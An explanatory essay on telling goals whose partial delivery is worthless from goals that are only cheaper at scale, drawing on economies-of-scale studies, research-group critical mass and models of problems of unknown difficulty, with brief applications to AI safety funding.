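# How to tell an indivisible goal from one that is only cheaper at scale

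## What makes a goal indivisible

A goal is indivisible when delivering part of it brings little or none of the benefit of delivering the whole. A bridge that stops halfway across a river carries no traffic, however cheaply it was built. By contrast, if a school orders 100 laptops and only 50 arrive, 50 pupils can start using them. The school may have paid more per laptop than it would have for a full delivery, since the lorry and the technician's visit cost the same either way, but that higher price doesn't make the goal indivisible.

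The two cases are easy to confuse because a small budget achieves little in both, but they call for different decisions. Somebody with half the money for the laptops should usually buy as many as they can, or find a second school to share the lorry. If they had half the money for the bridge and no prospect of the rest, they should spend it on something else. People have made all-or-nothing claims about eradicating diseases, lifting households out of poverty, protecting ecosystems and, more recently, making artificial intelligence safe. If such a claim is right, small steps achieve next to nothing, whereas if the goal is more like the laptops, they still make progress but cost more than they would at scale.

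### The case for small steps, and Schulman's reply

The best-known defence of small steps in government comes from political science, in Lindblom's *The Science of 'Muddling' Through* (1959). Lindblom imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy. Nobody in that job has the time or knowledge to rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, from strict central control to a wholly free market. Real administrators settle for a simple aim such as level prices, keep a few other goals in view, and compare a handful of policies that differ only a little from the current one. Lindblom thought this practice was sound as well as common, because officials can predict the effects of a small change better than those of a large one, and can more easily undo it if it goes wrong.

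The defence depends on the assumption that a small step achieves something. Schulman (1975) challenged this assumption in *Nonincremental Policy Making*. According to Schulman, political scientists had come to treat the benefits of policy as divisible goods, which governments hand out piecemeal in proportion to political power or publicised need. Schulman argued that some policies are indivisible, using manned space exploration as the example. In a later book, *Large-Scale Policy Making* (1980), Schulman argued that many public undertakings may fail because governments apply political and organisational resources on a smaller scale than the objective requires. The book also covers the special hazards of very large policies, so it is not a general argument for them.

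An underfunded programme may fail because its goal is worth nothing until complete. It may also fail because offices, vehicles and training used up the budget before the programme delivered anything, in which case the goal itself could be divisible, as supplying laptops is. These failures look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires assessing separately what partial delivery is worth and what it costs.

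### The benefit curve

Let q be the share of a goal delivered, from 0 to 1, and let V(q) be the value people get if delivery stops at that point, with full delivery set at 100%. V(q) is the goal's benefit curve. It excludes value that comes only from the prospect of finishing, such as what nine-tenths of a bridge is worth to a builder who can pay for the last tenth.

Most of the argument uses three shapes for the curve V(q), the value of delivering a fraction q of the goal. On a proportional curve, V(q) = q, so half the delivery gives half the value. An S-shaped curve, such as V(q) = q²/(q² + (1 − q)²), rises slowly at first, climbs faster through the middle and then levels off. On a curve that stays flat until completion, V(q) is zero for every q below 1.

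| Share delivered | Proportional | S-shaped | Flat until completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Slices and Lumps* (Fennell, 2019), a study of how law and markets divide things up and put them together, gives a standard illustration of the flat shape. A chasm is a thousand yards wide, and bridge material comes in hundred-yard segments. The first nine segments don't help anyone cross, the tenth provides the entire benefit, and an eleventh would be useless. This is because the segments are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are in place. Similarly, a car needs all four tyres to drive properly, and a fence must enclose the whole yard to keep a dog in.

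Preventing a harm can also be an indivisible goal. A power grid fails all at once when total demand passes a critical level, so if households must cut their use by a tenth to prevent a blackout, cutting it by a twentieth will not prevent one. Fennell treats avoiding a blackout or a fishery's collapse as something people have to assemble from many separate acts of restraint, much as builders assemble a bridge from its parts.

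Pure cases are rare, as Fennell concedes. Even a bridge can come at many levels of quality, a point Fennell takes from the political theorist Russell Hardin. An election is only partly indivisible. Votes short of a majority elect nobody, but a narrow defeat gives a party more reason to try again than a rout does, and a landslide may win it more than a bare victory. Exactly proportional goods are also rare, since few things come in any quantity. Real goals should therefore be judged by how close their benefit curve is to the flat shape. An indivisible goal is one whose curve stays near zero until delivery is complete or nearly so.

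Other goals have diminishing returns. If the laptops go first to pupils who have no computer at home, the first fifty may do much more good than the last fifty, and half the delivery would bring well over half the value. Fennell gives the example of mosquito nets. Once every household has them, the next dollar goes to something less effective. When returns diminish, a programme that stops early has already delivered the most valuable part of its benefits.

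### The cost curve

The cost curve, C(q), gives the cost of delivering each share of the goal. It depends on lorries, wages, machinery and skills, while the benefit curve depends on what people can do with what is delivered. Either can change without the other. A cheaper way of casting concrete lowers the cost of every segment of a bridge, but half a bridge is still as useless as before.

Plotting value directly against money causes confusion because it combines how much of the goal a budget buys with how much value that share brings. Fennell's curves do this, with dollars or other inputs on the horizontal axis and benefits on the vertical axis. Such a graph is a natural choice for a donor deciding how much to give. But if a budget B buys a share q(B) of the goal, the graph shows V(q(B)), which is flat wherever extra money buys no extra delivery or extra delivery brings no extra value. Nobody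 can tell which is the case from the flat stretch alone.

A numerical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that delivering n of the 100 laptops costs 40 + 0.6n. The 40 pays for things the school needs before the first laptop can arrive, and each laptop adds 0.6, so the full order costs 100. With half that budget, 10 is left after the fixed cost, which buys about 17 laptops. They cost roughly 3 each, compared with 1 each in the full order. A budget of 40 buys none. By contrast, a bridge of ten segments at 10 each has no fixed cost.

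| Budget | Laptops delivered | Share of full laptop benefit | Bridge segments delivered | Share of full bridge benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| 50 | about 17 | 17% | 5 | 0% |
| 70 | 50 | 50% | 7 | 0% |
| 94 | 90 | 90% | 9 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

Both projects have a spending threshold, 40 for the laptops and 100 for the bridge, but only the bridge is all-or-nothing. A donor who gave 40 to each would see no benefit from either and might well conclude that both goals were indivisible. Each laptop has its full value on the day it arrives, so the benefit curve for the laptops is a straight line throughout. Partial effort, which is spending some share of the resources, produced a much smaller share of partial delivery here because of the shape of C(q).

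The two cases call for different remedies. The school's problem is the fixed cost of 40, so it can look for someone who has already paid it. If a neighbouring school's lorry is already making the trip and its technician can stay for the afternoon, the school can spend a budget of 40 entirely on machines and buy 66. A pooled order or a rented warehouse might do the same. Cheaper segments help the bridge builder only if they make the whole span affordable.

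A project can have both problems. A railway needs heavy equipment before anyone can lay the first mile of track, and it may then carry no passengers until the track reaches a town. Each problem still needs separate evidence, because solving one does not solve the other.

### Two meanings of one word

Economists often use the word "indivisible", but usually for things other than goals. *Indivisibilities* (Baumol, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, defines an indivisible commodity as one that is unavailable below a minimum size, at least without a significant change in its quality. Baumol adds that indivisible inputs yield economies of scale, a fall in cost per unit as more units are produced. In the textbook case, a steelmaker cannot install half an open hearth furnace. "Lumpy input" is a clearer name for such an input, which a producer has to buy or build whole even though the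 output may be divisible, like steel sold by the tonne.

Economists tie indivisibility closely to cost, as *A Note on Indivisibilities, Specialization, and Economies of Scale* (Edwards and Starr, 1987) shows. Elementary textbooks gave indivisible equipment and specialisation as two separate reasons why large producers have lower costs. Adam Smith described the advantage of specialisation in the pin factory, where different workers perform the eighteen or so operations that go into a pin. Edwards and Starr argue that specialisation lowers costs at scale only because labour itself is indivisible, or because switching between tasks or learning them carries a fixed cost.

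In their model a firm can choose among several processes. Process k divides the work into k tasks, and its output is

y = bₖ · x₁^a₁ · x₂^a₂ · … · xₖ^aₖ

where each x is the amount of labour on one task, the exponents add up to 1, and bₖ measures how productive the process is. Because the exponents add up to 1, twice the labour on every task gives exactly twice the output, so no single process favours large firms. Edwards and Starr also assume that bₖ₊₁ is more than (k + 1)/k times bₖ. The point of this condition is to make finer division of the work pay. If a firm spreads the labour of L workers evenly over k equally weighted tasks, it produces bₖL/k, and the condition ensures that bₖ/k rises with k.

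If bₖ = k² and labour is perfectly divisible, one worker can give a third of the day to each of three tasks and produce 9 × 1/3, or 3 units. Three workers sharing the same tasks produce 9, which is also 3 each, so size brings no advantage. Edwards and Starr instead count labour only in whole workers, by rounding each worker's contribution to a task down to the nearest whole number. A lone worker who splits the day three ways then contributes nothing to any task, and must use the one-task process, which yields 1 unit. Two workers can run the two-task process and make 4, and three can run the three-task process and make 9. Output per worker rises from 1 to 2 to 3 entirely because of the rounding.

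In another version of the model, labour is still divisible, but each worker incurs a setup cost for every task they take up. The firm then has a similar reason to grow, because a larger workforce lets each person stay at one job. Smith attributed part of the factory's advantage to this effect, since workers who stay at one job lose less time switching between kinds of work.

In the model, the worker is indivisible, but a pin is useful however few are made, and one from a workshop of one fastens cloth as well as one from a factory of eighteen. So even a rigorous demonstration that an activity depends on lumpy inputs is only a reason to expect high unit costs at small scale, not an indivisible goal. Economies of scale can also arise without lumpy inputs. Edwards and Starr cite the economist Nicholas Kaldor for the point that the capacity of some equipment grows with its volume while its cost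 depends mainly on its surface, so a vessel holding eight times as much may need only four times the metal.

Schulman's claim that some policies are indivisible is about their benefits, so the word has nearly the opposite meaning there. Fennell recognizes the ambiguity and separates goods that are "lumpy in demand", such as the bridge, which people want whole, from goods that are "lumpy in supply", such as a car or a full-time job, which come whole even though many people would rather have a part. But Fennell still uses "indivisible" both for things that lose much of their value when divided and for things that are merely expensive to divide. One of the book's own examples shows why the two should be kept separate. The owners of a 642-foot cruise ship had it cut in two so that engineers could insert a new 49-foot section, which took roughly 450,000 worker-hours and increased the number of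 passengers by about 12%. Adding capacity this way is extremely awkward, but a passenger in one of the new cabins gets as good a cruise as anyone else on board.

### What a claim of indivisibility predicts

Calling a goal indivisible is a factual claim about V(q) that evidence can contradict. If the claim is true, people get almost no value at intermediate levels of delivery, and the last small part of the delivery brings most of the benefit. It must also be impossible to split the goal into smaller pieces that are useful alone.

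A goal is indivisible only if the curve rises steeply at or near the end. The S-shaped curve in the table rises steeply in the middle, and a programme that gets two-thirds of the way along it has already secured 80% of the value. Such a goal has a threshold, and efforts that fall well short of it may achieve little, but it would be wrong to tell the people running the programme that they must finish or have nothing.

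Advocates of a grand plan neglect the prediction about splitting more often than any other, because they tend to consider only one way to divide the goal. A bridge built to half its length is useless, but one built to half its width still gets people across, slowly, in a single lane. Fence panels along half of a yard's boundary keep nothing in, but the same panels could completely enclose a smaller pen. A claim that a goal is indivisible has to hold up against the most useful way of dividing it, and a sceptic is entitled to look for that way.

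Whether a goal is indivisible also depends on how much the goal includes. A national programme of a hundred bridges can be divisible even when each bridge is strictly indivisible, because a minister who has funded forty bridges has forty useful ones. Fennell similarly remarks that each item on a factory line is all-or-nothing, but that this hardly matters to a firm that makes hundreds a day. A programme can also be indivisible when its parts work individually, for example if a road needs a hundred bridges and forty working ones don't connect any two towns.

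To learn what partial delivery is worth, researchers have to study places where delivery was partial, such as those where a campaign stopped short, and ask what people still had afterwards. Field experiments can go further by giving different amounts to comparable groups and measuring the results, but few include enough cases near full delivery to reveal a steep rise in benefit there. Observational data are more plentiful but harder to interpret, because places that received most of a programme usually differ in other ways from those that received little. Averages can also hide thresholds. If a hundred villages each have a sharp threshold, but at different levels, their average benefit will climb smoothly. That curve correctly describes the villages as a group, but a researcher who sees only the average will miss the threshold in each village.

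In a laboratory, an experimenter can create the flat curve by paying a group only if its members' contributions reach a set total. The results show how people behave when they face such a curve, but not whether any goal outside the laboratory has one. Theorists can work out what follows from a curve of a given shape, including what to do when nobody knows where the threshold lies, but they too need other evidence to establish the shape for a real goal.

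Cost studies are often the most precise evidence available, but they are the least direct evidence on whether a goal is indivisible. They trace C(q), and with good data they can locate the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which cost per unit stops falling noticeably. A small school can use such a figure to learn how much it overpays for each laptop, but it has to find out in the classroom whether one laptop is useful without the other ninety-nine.

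## Cost studies and the smallest efficient size

Most studies of small-scale production costs concern factories. Economists use them to estimate the minimum efficient scale, where cost per unit levels off, and how much more each unit costs in a smaller plant, such as one a third of that size. The extra cost matters more for deciding whether small steps are wasted, because a plant far below the efficient size may still produce almost as cheaply as a large one.

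### Engineering estimates

*Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale* (Smith, 1955) describes one way to find the efficient size, which is to design plants on paper. For each step of production, the investigator works out how much labour, fuel and material is needed at several rates of output. Adding up the steps gives the inputs for a whole plant, and multiplying those by their prices gives its cost. Repeating the calculation for larger and larger plants gives a cost curve. Every plant on the curve can make the same product with the same generation of technology, which real plants seldom do.

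Other investigators ask the people who run the plants. In the early 1950s, the economist Joe Bain sent questionnaires to managers in 20 American manufacturing industries and followed up with interviews. According to Bain's encyclopedia entry *Economies of Scale*, one plant of the minimum efficient size would have supplied 15% to 25% of its market in two of these industries, and less than 2.5% in five. Plants a quarter to half the efficient size had significantly higher costs in only about 40% of the industries.

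Such estimates depend on expert judgement about plants that may not exist, and they usually leave out the cost of delivering goods to customers. Lecraw's survey for a royal commission, *Economies of Scale in Canadian Manufacturing* (1978), gives an example. The economist F. M. Scherer and colleagues had calculated that about three breweries and seven cement plants of efficient size could supply all of Canada, but the four largest firms in each industry ran 36 breweries and 16 cement plants. Canadians live so far apart that a small brewery nearby may deliver beer more cheaply than a large one on the other side of the country.

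The result also depends on which designs the engineers consider. Cantley and Glagolev (1978), in *Problems of Scale*, warn that curves on which very small plants look prohibitively expensive are sometimes based on a single technology that suits one size of plant. Someone who wanted a small plant might find a cheaper way to build it. Lecraw mentions Emerson Electric, an American manufacturer that pursued the lowest costs in its industry by putting small plants in low-wage areas, although an engineer who looked only at the plants' size would have called them inefficient.

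### The survivor technique

In *The Economies of Scale*, Stigler (1958) proposed inferring the efficient size from the results of competition. The researcher sorts an industry's plants into size classes at two dates and looks for classes whose share of output has grown. If the share of plants making under 1,000 tonnes a year falls from 40% to 25%, while that of larger plants grows, the efficient size probably begins at around 1,000 tonnes. The method needs no accounting data, and it reflects transport, management and every other cost a firm must cover. *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale* (Giordano, 2003) describes how economists have since refined it.

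The main criticism of these estimates, according to *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973), is that success in the market often has other causes. Lecraw's survey compares survivor estimates for Canada by the economist P. K. Gorecki with engineering estimates for the same industries. For shoes the two are fairly close, with a survivor estimate of 1.0% of the industry's total size and an engineering estimate of 1.7%. For integrated steelworks they are 0.2% and 38.5%. For refrigerators they are 3.7% and 143%, so by the engineering estimate one efficient plant would be bigger than Canada's entire industry. Lecraw attributes the gaps to tariffs, which shielded small Canadian plants from foreign competitors and let them survive whether or not they were efficient.

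Even in an open market, the survivor technique does not measure the cost penalty for small plants. Lecraw notes that where firms all sell the same product, a cost advantage of just 5% can matter a good deal. Small plants with costs 5% higher than their rivals' may therefore close, just as they would if their costs were 50% higher. The closures would not show that the plants' products were useless.

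### Statistical cost functions and the Bell System

Statisticians fit a curve relating the recorded costs of real plants or firms to their output. Smith lists several problems with this method. Plants differ in age and technology as well as in size, and many of them run above or below their most efficient output. A factory with several products has to divide its shared costs among them by some arbitrary rule. The products themselves may differ too. In one survey of tyre makers, the four largest firms spent 69% more per tyre on selling and administration than ten others. Some of that money went on building a brand through advertising such as the "Firestone Hour", and a statistician could easily mistake it for a cost of being large.

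A fitted cost function can also help to show whether one firm could supply a market more cheaply than several. Economists call a cost function subadditive if this is true however the output is divided. For a firm with two products, in quantities x and y, it means that

C(x₁ + x₂, y₁ + y₂) < C(x₁, y₁) + C(x₂, y₂)

for every possible pair of smaller firms. An industry with such a cost function is a natural monopoly. AT&T made this claim about its Bell System, the American telephone network, when the US government sued to break it up.

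Evans and Heckman (1984), in *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function*, used data from 1947 to 1977 to test the claim that Bell was a natural monopoly. They estimated Bell's total cost from its local and long-distance output, the prices of capital, labour and materials, and an index of technology. They then used the fitted function to calculate what two hypothetical firms would have spent to produce the same output between them, and concluded that Bell was not a natural monopoly. One cheaper way of splitting the output is enough to refute the claim, but failing to find one among the splits tested would not prove it.

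Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, used the same data and type of equation as Evans and Heckman but reached the opposite conclusion for all 20 years they examined. They fitted a lower boundary to Bell's costs, whereas Evans and Heckman had fitted an average relationship, and they required the boundary to satisfy certain constraints from economic theory. In a reply that Charnes and colleagues reprint, Evans and Heckman argued that the constraints produced the difference and that the fitting method hardly mattered. They also called the Bell data "fragile" and uninformative without extra assumptions.

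That last point is hard to dispute. The equation began with 32 coefficients, one more than the number of yearly observations. Assumptions from economic theory reduced the coefficients to 21, but Evans and Heckman's own statistical tests had rejected those assumptions. Bell's costs, output and technology also rose fairly smoothly together, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of technical progress. Several later studies fitted other equations and found that Bell had been a natural monopoly after all.

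### How much more a small plant pays

Gorecki also made rough estimates of how much unit costs rise in plants at a third of the minimum efficient scale. Lecraw reproduces them for 16 Canadian industries, eight of which appear below. The last column converts each cost penalty into a point on the cost curve C(q), giving the cost of making a third of an efficient plant's output as a percentage of the cost of its full output.

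| Industry | Extra cost per unit at a third of efficient size | Cost of a third of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes (non-rubber) | 1.5% | 34% |
| Cigarettes | 2.2% | 34% |
| Oil refining | 4.8% | 35% |
| Brewing | 5.0% | 35% |
| Cotton and synthetic fabric | 7.6% | 36% |
| Integrated steel | 11.0% | 37% |
| Portland cement | 26.0% | 42% |
| Bricks | 37.5% | 46% |

The average penalty across the 16 industries is about 9%, and in half of them it is 5% or less. Even a brickworks, which has the highest penalty, can make a third as many bricks for less than half the total cost, and a builder can use every one of them. A firm that competes on price might not survive at that size. A government or charity that gives its product away doesn't have to match a rival's price, so it can accept a 9% penalty and still achieve nearly as much with each pound.

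These figures probably understate the cost of being small, because they leave out the expense of making many different products in one factory. Lecraw considers this a bigger problem for Canada than the size of its plants. Scherer and colleagues found that makers of antifriction bearings could cut manufacturing costs by up to 50% if they produced enough to switch from small batches to a continuous line.

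The penalty may also grow quickly below a third of the efficient size. Cantley and Glagolev give Soviet figures for thermal power stations over a wider range of sizes. A 200-megawatt station, one-twelfth the size of the largest, needed more than four times as many operating staff per unit of capacity. Its electricity cost 43% more but was just as useful to buyers.

### Economies of scale without lumpy inputs

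Bain wrote that plants would have no economies of scale if every input were infinitely divisible. The geometry of tanks and boilers, which Edwards and Starr mention in passing, is enough to refute this.

Suppose a tank's cost depends only on the metal in its walls, which are equally thick at every size. A cube-shaped tank with sides of length L holds L³ and needs 6L² of metal, or 6/L for each unit of capacity. If v is the capacity, total cost grows as v^(2/3) and cost per unit falls as v^(−1/3). A tank with a third of the capacity therefore costs about 44% more per unit. If tanks make up a fifth of a large plant's costs, and all its other costs are proportional to output, a plant with a third of the capacity has unit costs that are higher by a fifth of 44%, or about 9%, which happens to match the average in Gorecki's figures.

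Builders can make a tank of any size, so the cost curve is smooth, and small tanks cost more per litre purely because of their shape. A defender of Bain might still call a tank indivisible because a finished one can't be cut in half and used as two, but that doesn't prevent builders from making smaller tanks. Real plants also contain much besides tanks. In the Soviet power stations, capital cost per unit of capacity fell by 40% over a twelvefold increase in size, whereas the geometric rule alone would give a fall of 56%.

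### Critical mass in research groups

University managers and funders often say that a research group needs a critical mass. In its strong form, the claim is that groups below a certain size cannot do good work. If that is true, a budget for three researchers might be as useless as half a bridge. (In studies of social conventions, "critical mass" instead means the number of people beyond which a change sustains itself.)

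In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) examined the idea using Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which experts rated the work of university groups in each discipline. Kenna and Berche scored each group with the English funding council's formula for allocating money, which counted world-leading research in full, internationally excellent research as three-sevenths, and internationally recognised research as one-seventh. They then plotted this score, a measure of quality per head, against the number of researchers in the group.

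In most disciplines, quality rose with size up to a breakpoint, then rose more slowly or levelled off. Kenna and Berche argue that this happens because researchers benefit from working with one another. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so each member has more potential collaborators as the group grows. Eventually the group becomes too large for everyone to work with everyone else, and it splits into subgroups.

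They define critical mass as half the breakpoint, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that quality per head is 20 + 2N in groups of up to 12 people, the breakpoint, and stays at 44 in larger ones. An extra researcher then adds 44 to the total output of a large group. In a group of nine, the total rises from 9 × 38 = 342 to 10 × 40 = 400, a gain of 58, because the other nine also benefit. In a group of three, it rises from 78 to 112, a gain of only 34. A funder with one post to fund should therefore prefer the large group to the group of three. Once the smaller group has six people, half the breakpoint, it becomes the better choice.

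Critical mass in this sense is a guide to where to put the next researcher. Quality per head does not jump when a group reaches it. In the example, it rises steadily from 30 in a group of five to 32 in a group of six and 34 in a group of seven. Members of the group of three are about 40% less productive than those of a large group, but their work still has value.

| Discipline | Groups assessed | Estimated critical mass |
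|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 |
| Biology | 51 | 10.4 ± 1.6 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 18.1 ± 6.4 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 |

Kenna and Berche also describe critical mass as the size below which a group risks extinction, and *Two cultures* (2020), a retrospective on this research, still calls it the smallest size viable in the long term. Their data provide little support for that, because the scores come from a single exercise and the analysis did not follow groups over time to see which ones closed. The smallest chemistry group had ten members. Kenna and Berche take this as a sign that smaller groups had already died out, but they did not trace what happened to those groups.

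The direction of causation is also uncertain, because good groups attract money and staff. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but doubt it is the main reason for the pattern. They argue that if it were, size and quality would keep rising together until groups reached the maximum possible score, with no earlier breakpoint. A study that measured the same groups as they grew would be more convincing.

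Kenna and Berche themselves reject the strong claim. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies their model to statistics groups, describes a point beyond which the benefits of size shrink, not one at which quality rises sharply. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015) states that there is "clearly" no size below which high-quality research is impossible, and reports that multiple analyses of citation counts had found no evidence of such a threshold. Their model describes averages, which could hide thresholds that vary from group to group. But Berche and colleagues also note that some small groups do as well as large ones, or better, which is direct evidence against any threshold that applies to every group.

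On this evidence, a small AI safety team is probably less productive per person than a larger one, but not worthless. None of these studies measured AI safety teams, so the size of the difference is unclear. The nearest discipline is computer science, where Kenna and Berche found that three values for the critical mass (5.6, 16.3 and 24.6) fit the data almost equally well. They suspect that computer science combines several fields with different ways of working, and the same may be true of AI safety. Two people working on theory might lose as little from isolation as pure mathematicians do, while a team running large experiments might be more like a physics group. To find out, researchers could ask experts to rate anonymized work from safety teams of various sizes, and repeat this as the teams grow.

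### What a cost per unit takes for granted

To calculate a cost per unit, an investigator must choose a unit and assume that each one is worth having. That assumption is false for an indivisible goal, so the results can be badly misleading. In the earlier example of the bridge and the laptops, every bridge segment costs the same, so a cost study would show no penalty for small scale and would put the minimum efficient scale at one segment. It would show a heavy penalty for a small order of laptops. Anyone who used cost data to look for indivisible goals would therefore choose the laptops instead of the bridge.

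The investigator could instead define the unit as a completed crossing, but would think to do so only after learning that half a bridge is useless, which the builder's invoices do not show. Telephone networks raise a similar difficulty. A telephone is worth more when its owner can call more people, so a network that connects half the country may have much less than half the value of one that connects everybody. The dispute over the Bell System could not have settled whether this is true, since it concerned only the cost of supplying a given amount of local and long-distance service.

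When a claim of indivisibility is based on the failure of a small programme, cost data can still undermine it by showing that overheads used up the budget before the programme delivered anything.

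## Why an unknown threshold makes partial effort worth something

Unlike the bridge builder and the school, many people who pursue indivisible goals don't know how much it will take to finish. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture has no theorem until the last step is in place, and may not know whether that step is months or decades away. A little more work therefore has some chance of completing the proof, and that chance is worth something.

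### A model of problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project, sets out a simple model of this situation. It addresses one-off problems such as designing an economical fusion reactor, and contrasts them with giving a laptop to every child, a task that is hard but has a fairly predictable cost.

In the model, people solve the problem when their total spending reaches its difficulty, D, and they get no benefit before then, but nobody knows D. The essay suggests a test for this kind of ignorance: there is no X for which you would put more than a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X.

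Somebody that unsure has little reason to think D is more likely to lie between 10 and 20 than between 500 and 1,000. The model therefore gives every doubling the same probability, which makes D "log-uniform". If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, then the logarithm of D is equally likely to fall anywhere along a stretch of length ln(y/x). Spending z covers ln(z/x) of that stretch, so

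chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve is the chance that one more unit of spending, at the point z, will be the one that solves the problem:

marginal chance at z = 1 / (z · ln(y/x))

Suppose x is 10 and y is 1,000. Spending 100 units then gives a 50% chance of success, because 100 is halfway between 10 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. If everyone knew that D was 101, the same 100 units would be worthless.

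Both formulas use only what people know at the outset. Once people have spent z without success, they know that D is higher than z, and the marginal chance becomes 1/(z · ln(y/z)).

| Total spent | Chance of success by then | Chance that the next unit succeeds, judged at the outset | The same, once all earlier spending has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 35% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
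| 100 | 50% | 0.22% | 0.43% |
| 200 | 65% | 0.11% | 0.31% |
| 500 | 85% | 0.04% | 0.29% |
| 900 | 98% | 0.02% | 1.1% |

Each doubling of the total adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, so the expected return, or the average value of the effort over its possible outcomes, grows with the logarithm of spending. The last column rises near the end only because the example assumes no difficulty above 1,000. A Pareto distribution, which other researchers had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI, has no upper limit. With that distribution, the marginal chance after failure is α/z, which keeps falling as z grows. The value of α depends on how likely very high difficulties are.

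The example also assumes less uncertainty than the essay's test requires, since it puts a 50% chance on D lying between 10 and 100. Raising y to 100,000 lowers that chance to 25% and halves the marginal chance at 100 units, as judged at the outset. Wider uncertainty spreads the same total probability over a larger range, so each unit of effort is less likely to be the decisive one.

### Partial effort and partial delivery

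Spending 100 units gives the research funder an even chance of a complete solution and an even chance of none. A school with no fixed costs that spends half its budget on laptops has the same expected return of 50%, and in both cases expected value rises smoothly with spending. But the school is certain to get 50 laptops, while the funder will either solve the problem or not.

Finding out before the work begins whether D is above 100 would be worth at least 50 units on average to a funder with exactly 100 units to spend, because half the time it would save the whole budget for something else. With the school, there is nothing comparable to find out. The funder should also consider whether anyone will continue the work, because a project that closes for good at 100 units may achieve nothing. Even answering most of a problem's sub-questions may achieve little, because one of them may contain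 nearly all the difficulty, as the Global Priorities Project essay points out.

Uncertainty about the threshold smooths the expected return on effort, but it does not make a half-finished result useful. A small contribution toward an indivisible goal can therefore be worth making, and a smooth expected return does not prove that a goal is divisible.

Small contributions can even be worthwhile when everyone knows the threshold, provided that other people will keep going. If D is 1,000 and others are spending 100 a year until they get there, an extra 50 units brings the solution forward by six months. Cotton-Barratt builds on this in a follow-up essay, which assumes that other funders do not react to the extra money. For a problem on which the world spends R a year, and whose solution would be worth B a year, the value of one more dollar is roughly

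p · B / (R · ln(y/z))

where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses at $5 billion a year in spending, $1,000 billion a year in benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is now. The result is about $22 of benefit per dollar. Because of the logarithm, raising the 100 to 10,000 would only halve it. These are illustrative guesses, and Cotton-Barratt treats the answer as a reason to do a more careful calculation. The formula also assumes that a late solution is still worth having. If the solution must come before some deadline, bringing it forward is useless unless it then arrives in time, which is a central issue in models of AI risk.

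### Where the smoothing fails

The expected gain from one more unit of effort is the benefit of crossing the threshold, D, multiplied by the probability that this unit crosses it. Not knowing D makes effort worthwhile only if D might be low enough for that effort to reach.

A known minimum cost can leave partial effort with no chance of success. The Global Priorities Project essay describes a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part that will certainly cost 1,000. If the unknown task is the one in the table, there is no chance of finishing for less than 1,010, while 1,100 gives a 50% chance. A funder with 500 and no prospect of more therefore cannot succeed, just like someone with half the money for a bridge, however uncertain the rest of the project is.

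The essay's other example is a slow method that is sure to work at a cost of 100,000, when a quicker method may also exist. If there is a 40% chance that no quicker method exists, the expected return rises gradually with spending, then jumps by 40 percentage points when spending reaches 100,000. A team that has spent 99,000 on the slow method, and has looked for shortcuts without finding any, therefore has strong reason to continue.

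People may also know that they are nowhere near a solution. Nobody thinks another $100 spent on fusion will solve it today, although the money may bring the solution slightly closer if others continue. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the model may be badly wrong for sending people to other stars, because success is not yet plausible at anything close to current spending.

Finally, the problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. Continued failure makes this more likely, which the table doesn't take into account. Suppose the problem initially has a one-in-five chance of having no solution, and that otherwise D is log-uniform between 10 and 1,000. After 500 units of work without success, the chance that it has no solution rises to 62%. The next unit's chance of success is then about 0.11%, not the 0.29% in the table.

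### Objections to logarithmic returns

The log-uniform assumption is a convenience, as the Global Priorities Project essay acknowledges. No distribution can give equal probability to infinitely many doublings, so someone has to choose the bounds x and y, and for a truly unfamiliar problem both are guesses. The essay also doesn't test the assumption against problems that people have solved, so the smooth curve is a reasonable way to describe ignorance but not evidence about how research progresses.

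The assumption makes the value of extra work proportional to 1/z, so a problem that has received a tenth of the money offers ten times the return, all else being equal. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, similarly ranks problems by their scale, their tractability and how neglected they are. Cotton-Barratt notes that the model leads to nearly the same three factors and takes this as some support for them. The support is weak, since the factor 1/z comes directly from the assumption that every doubling is equally likely.

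*Against neglectedness* objects that the 80,000 Hours framework does not apply where progress does little or no good until the whole job is finished. This is correct if people know roughly what the whole job will cost. A bridge with one segment in place is more neglected than one with eight, but a donor who can pay for two segments should choose the bridge with eight. If the cost is very uncertain, the expected return may still fall as spending grows, even though the goal is all-or-nothing. The objection therefore depends on how much people know about the total cost, D, as well as on the benefit curve.

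A low z may also be a bad sign. Other funders might have stayed away because they knew the problem was harder than it looks. In that case, the formula makes funding it look like a better bargain than it is, because it leaves out what they knew.

### The same dispute in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about shoppers and voters. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) defended consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, against critics who say it excuses people whose individual acts seem to change nothing, such as someone who buys one factory-farmed chicken.

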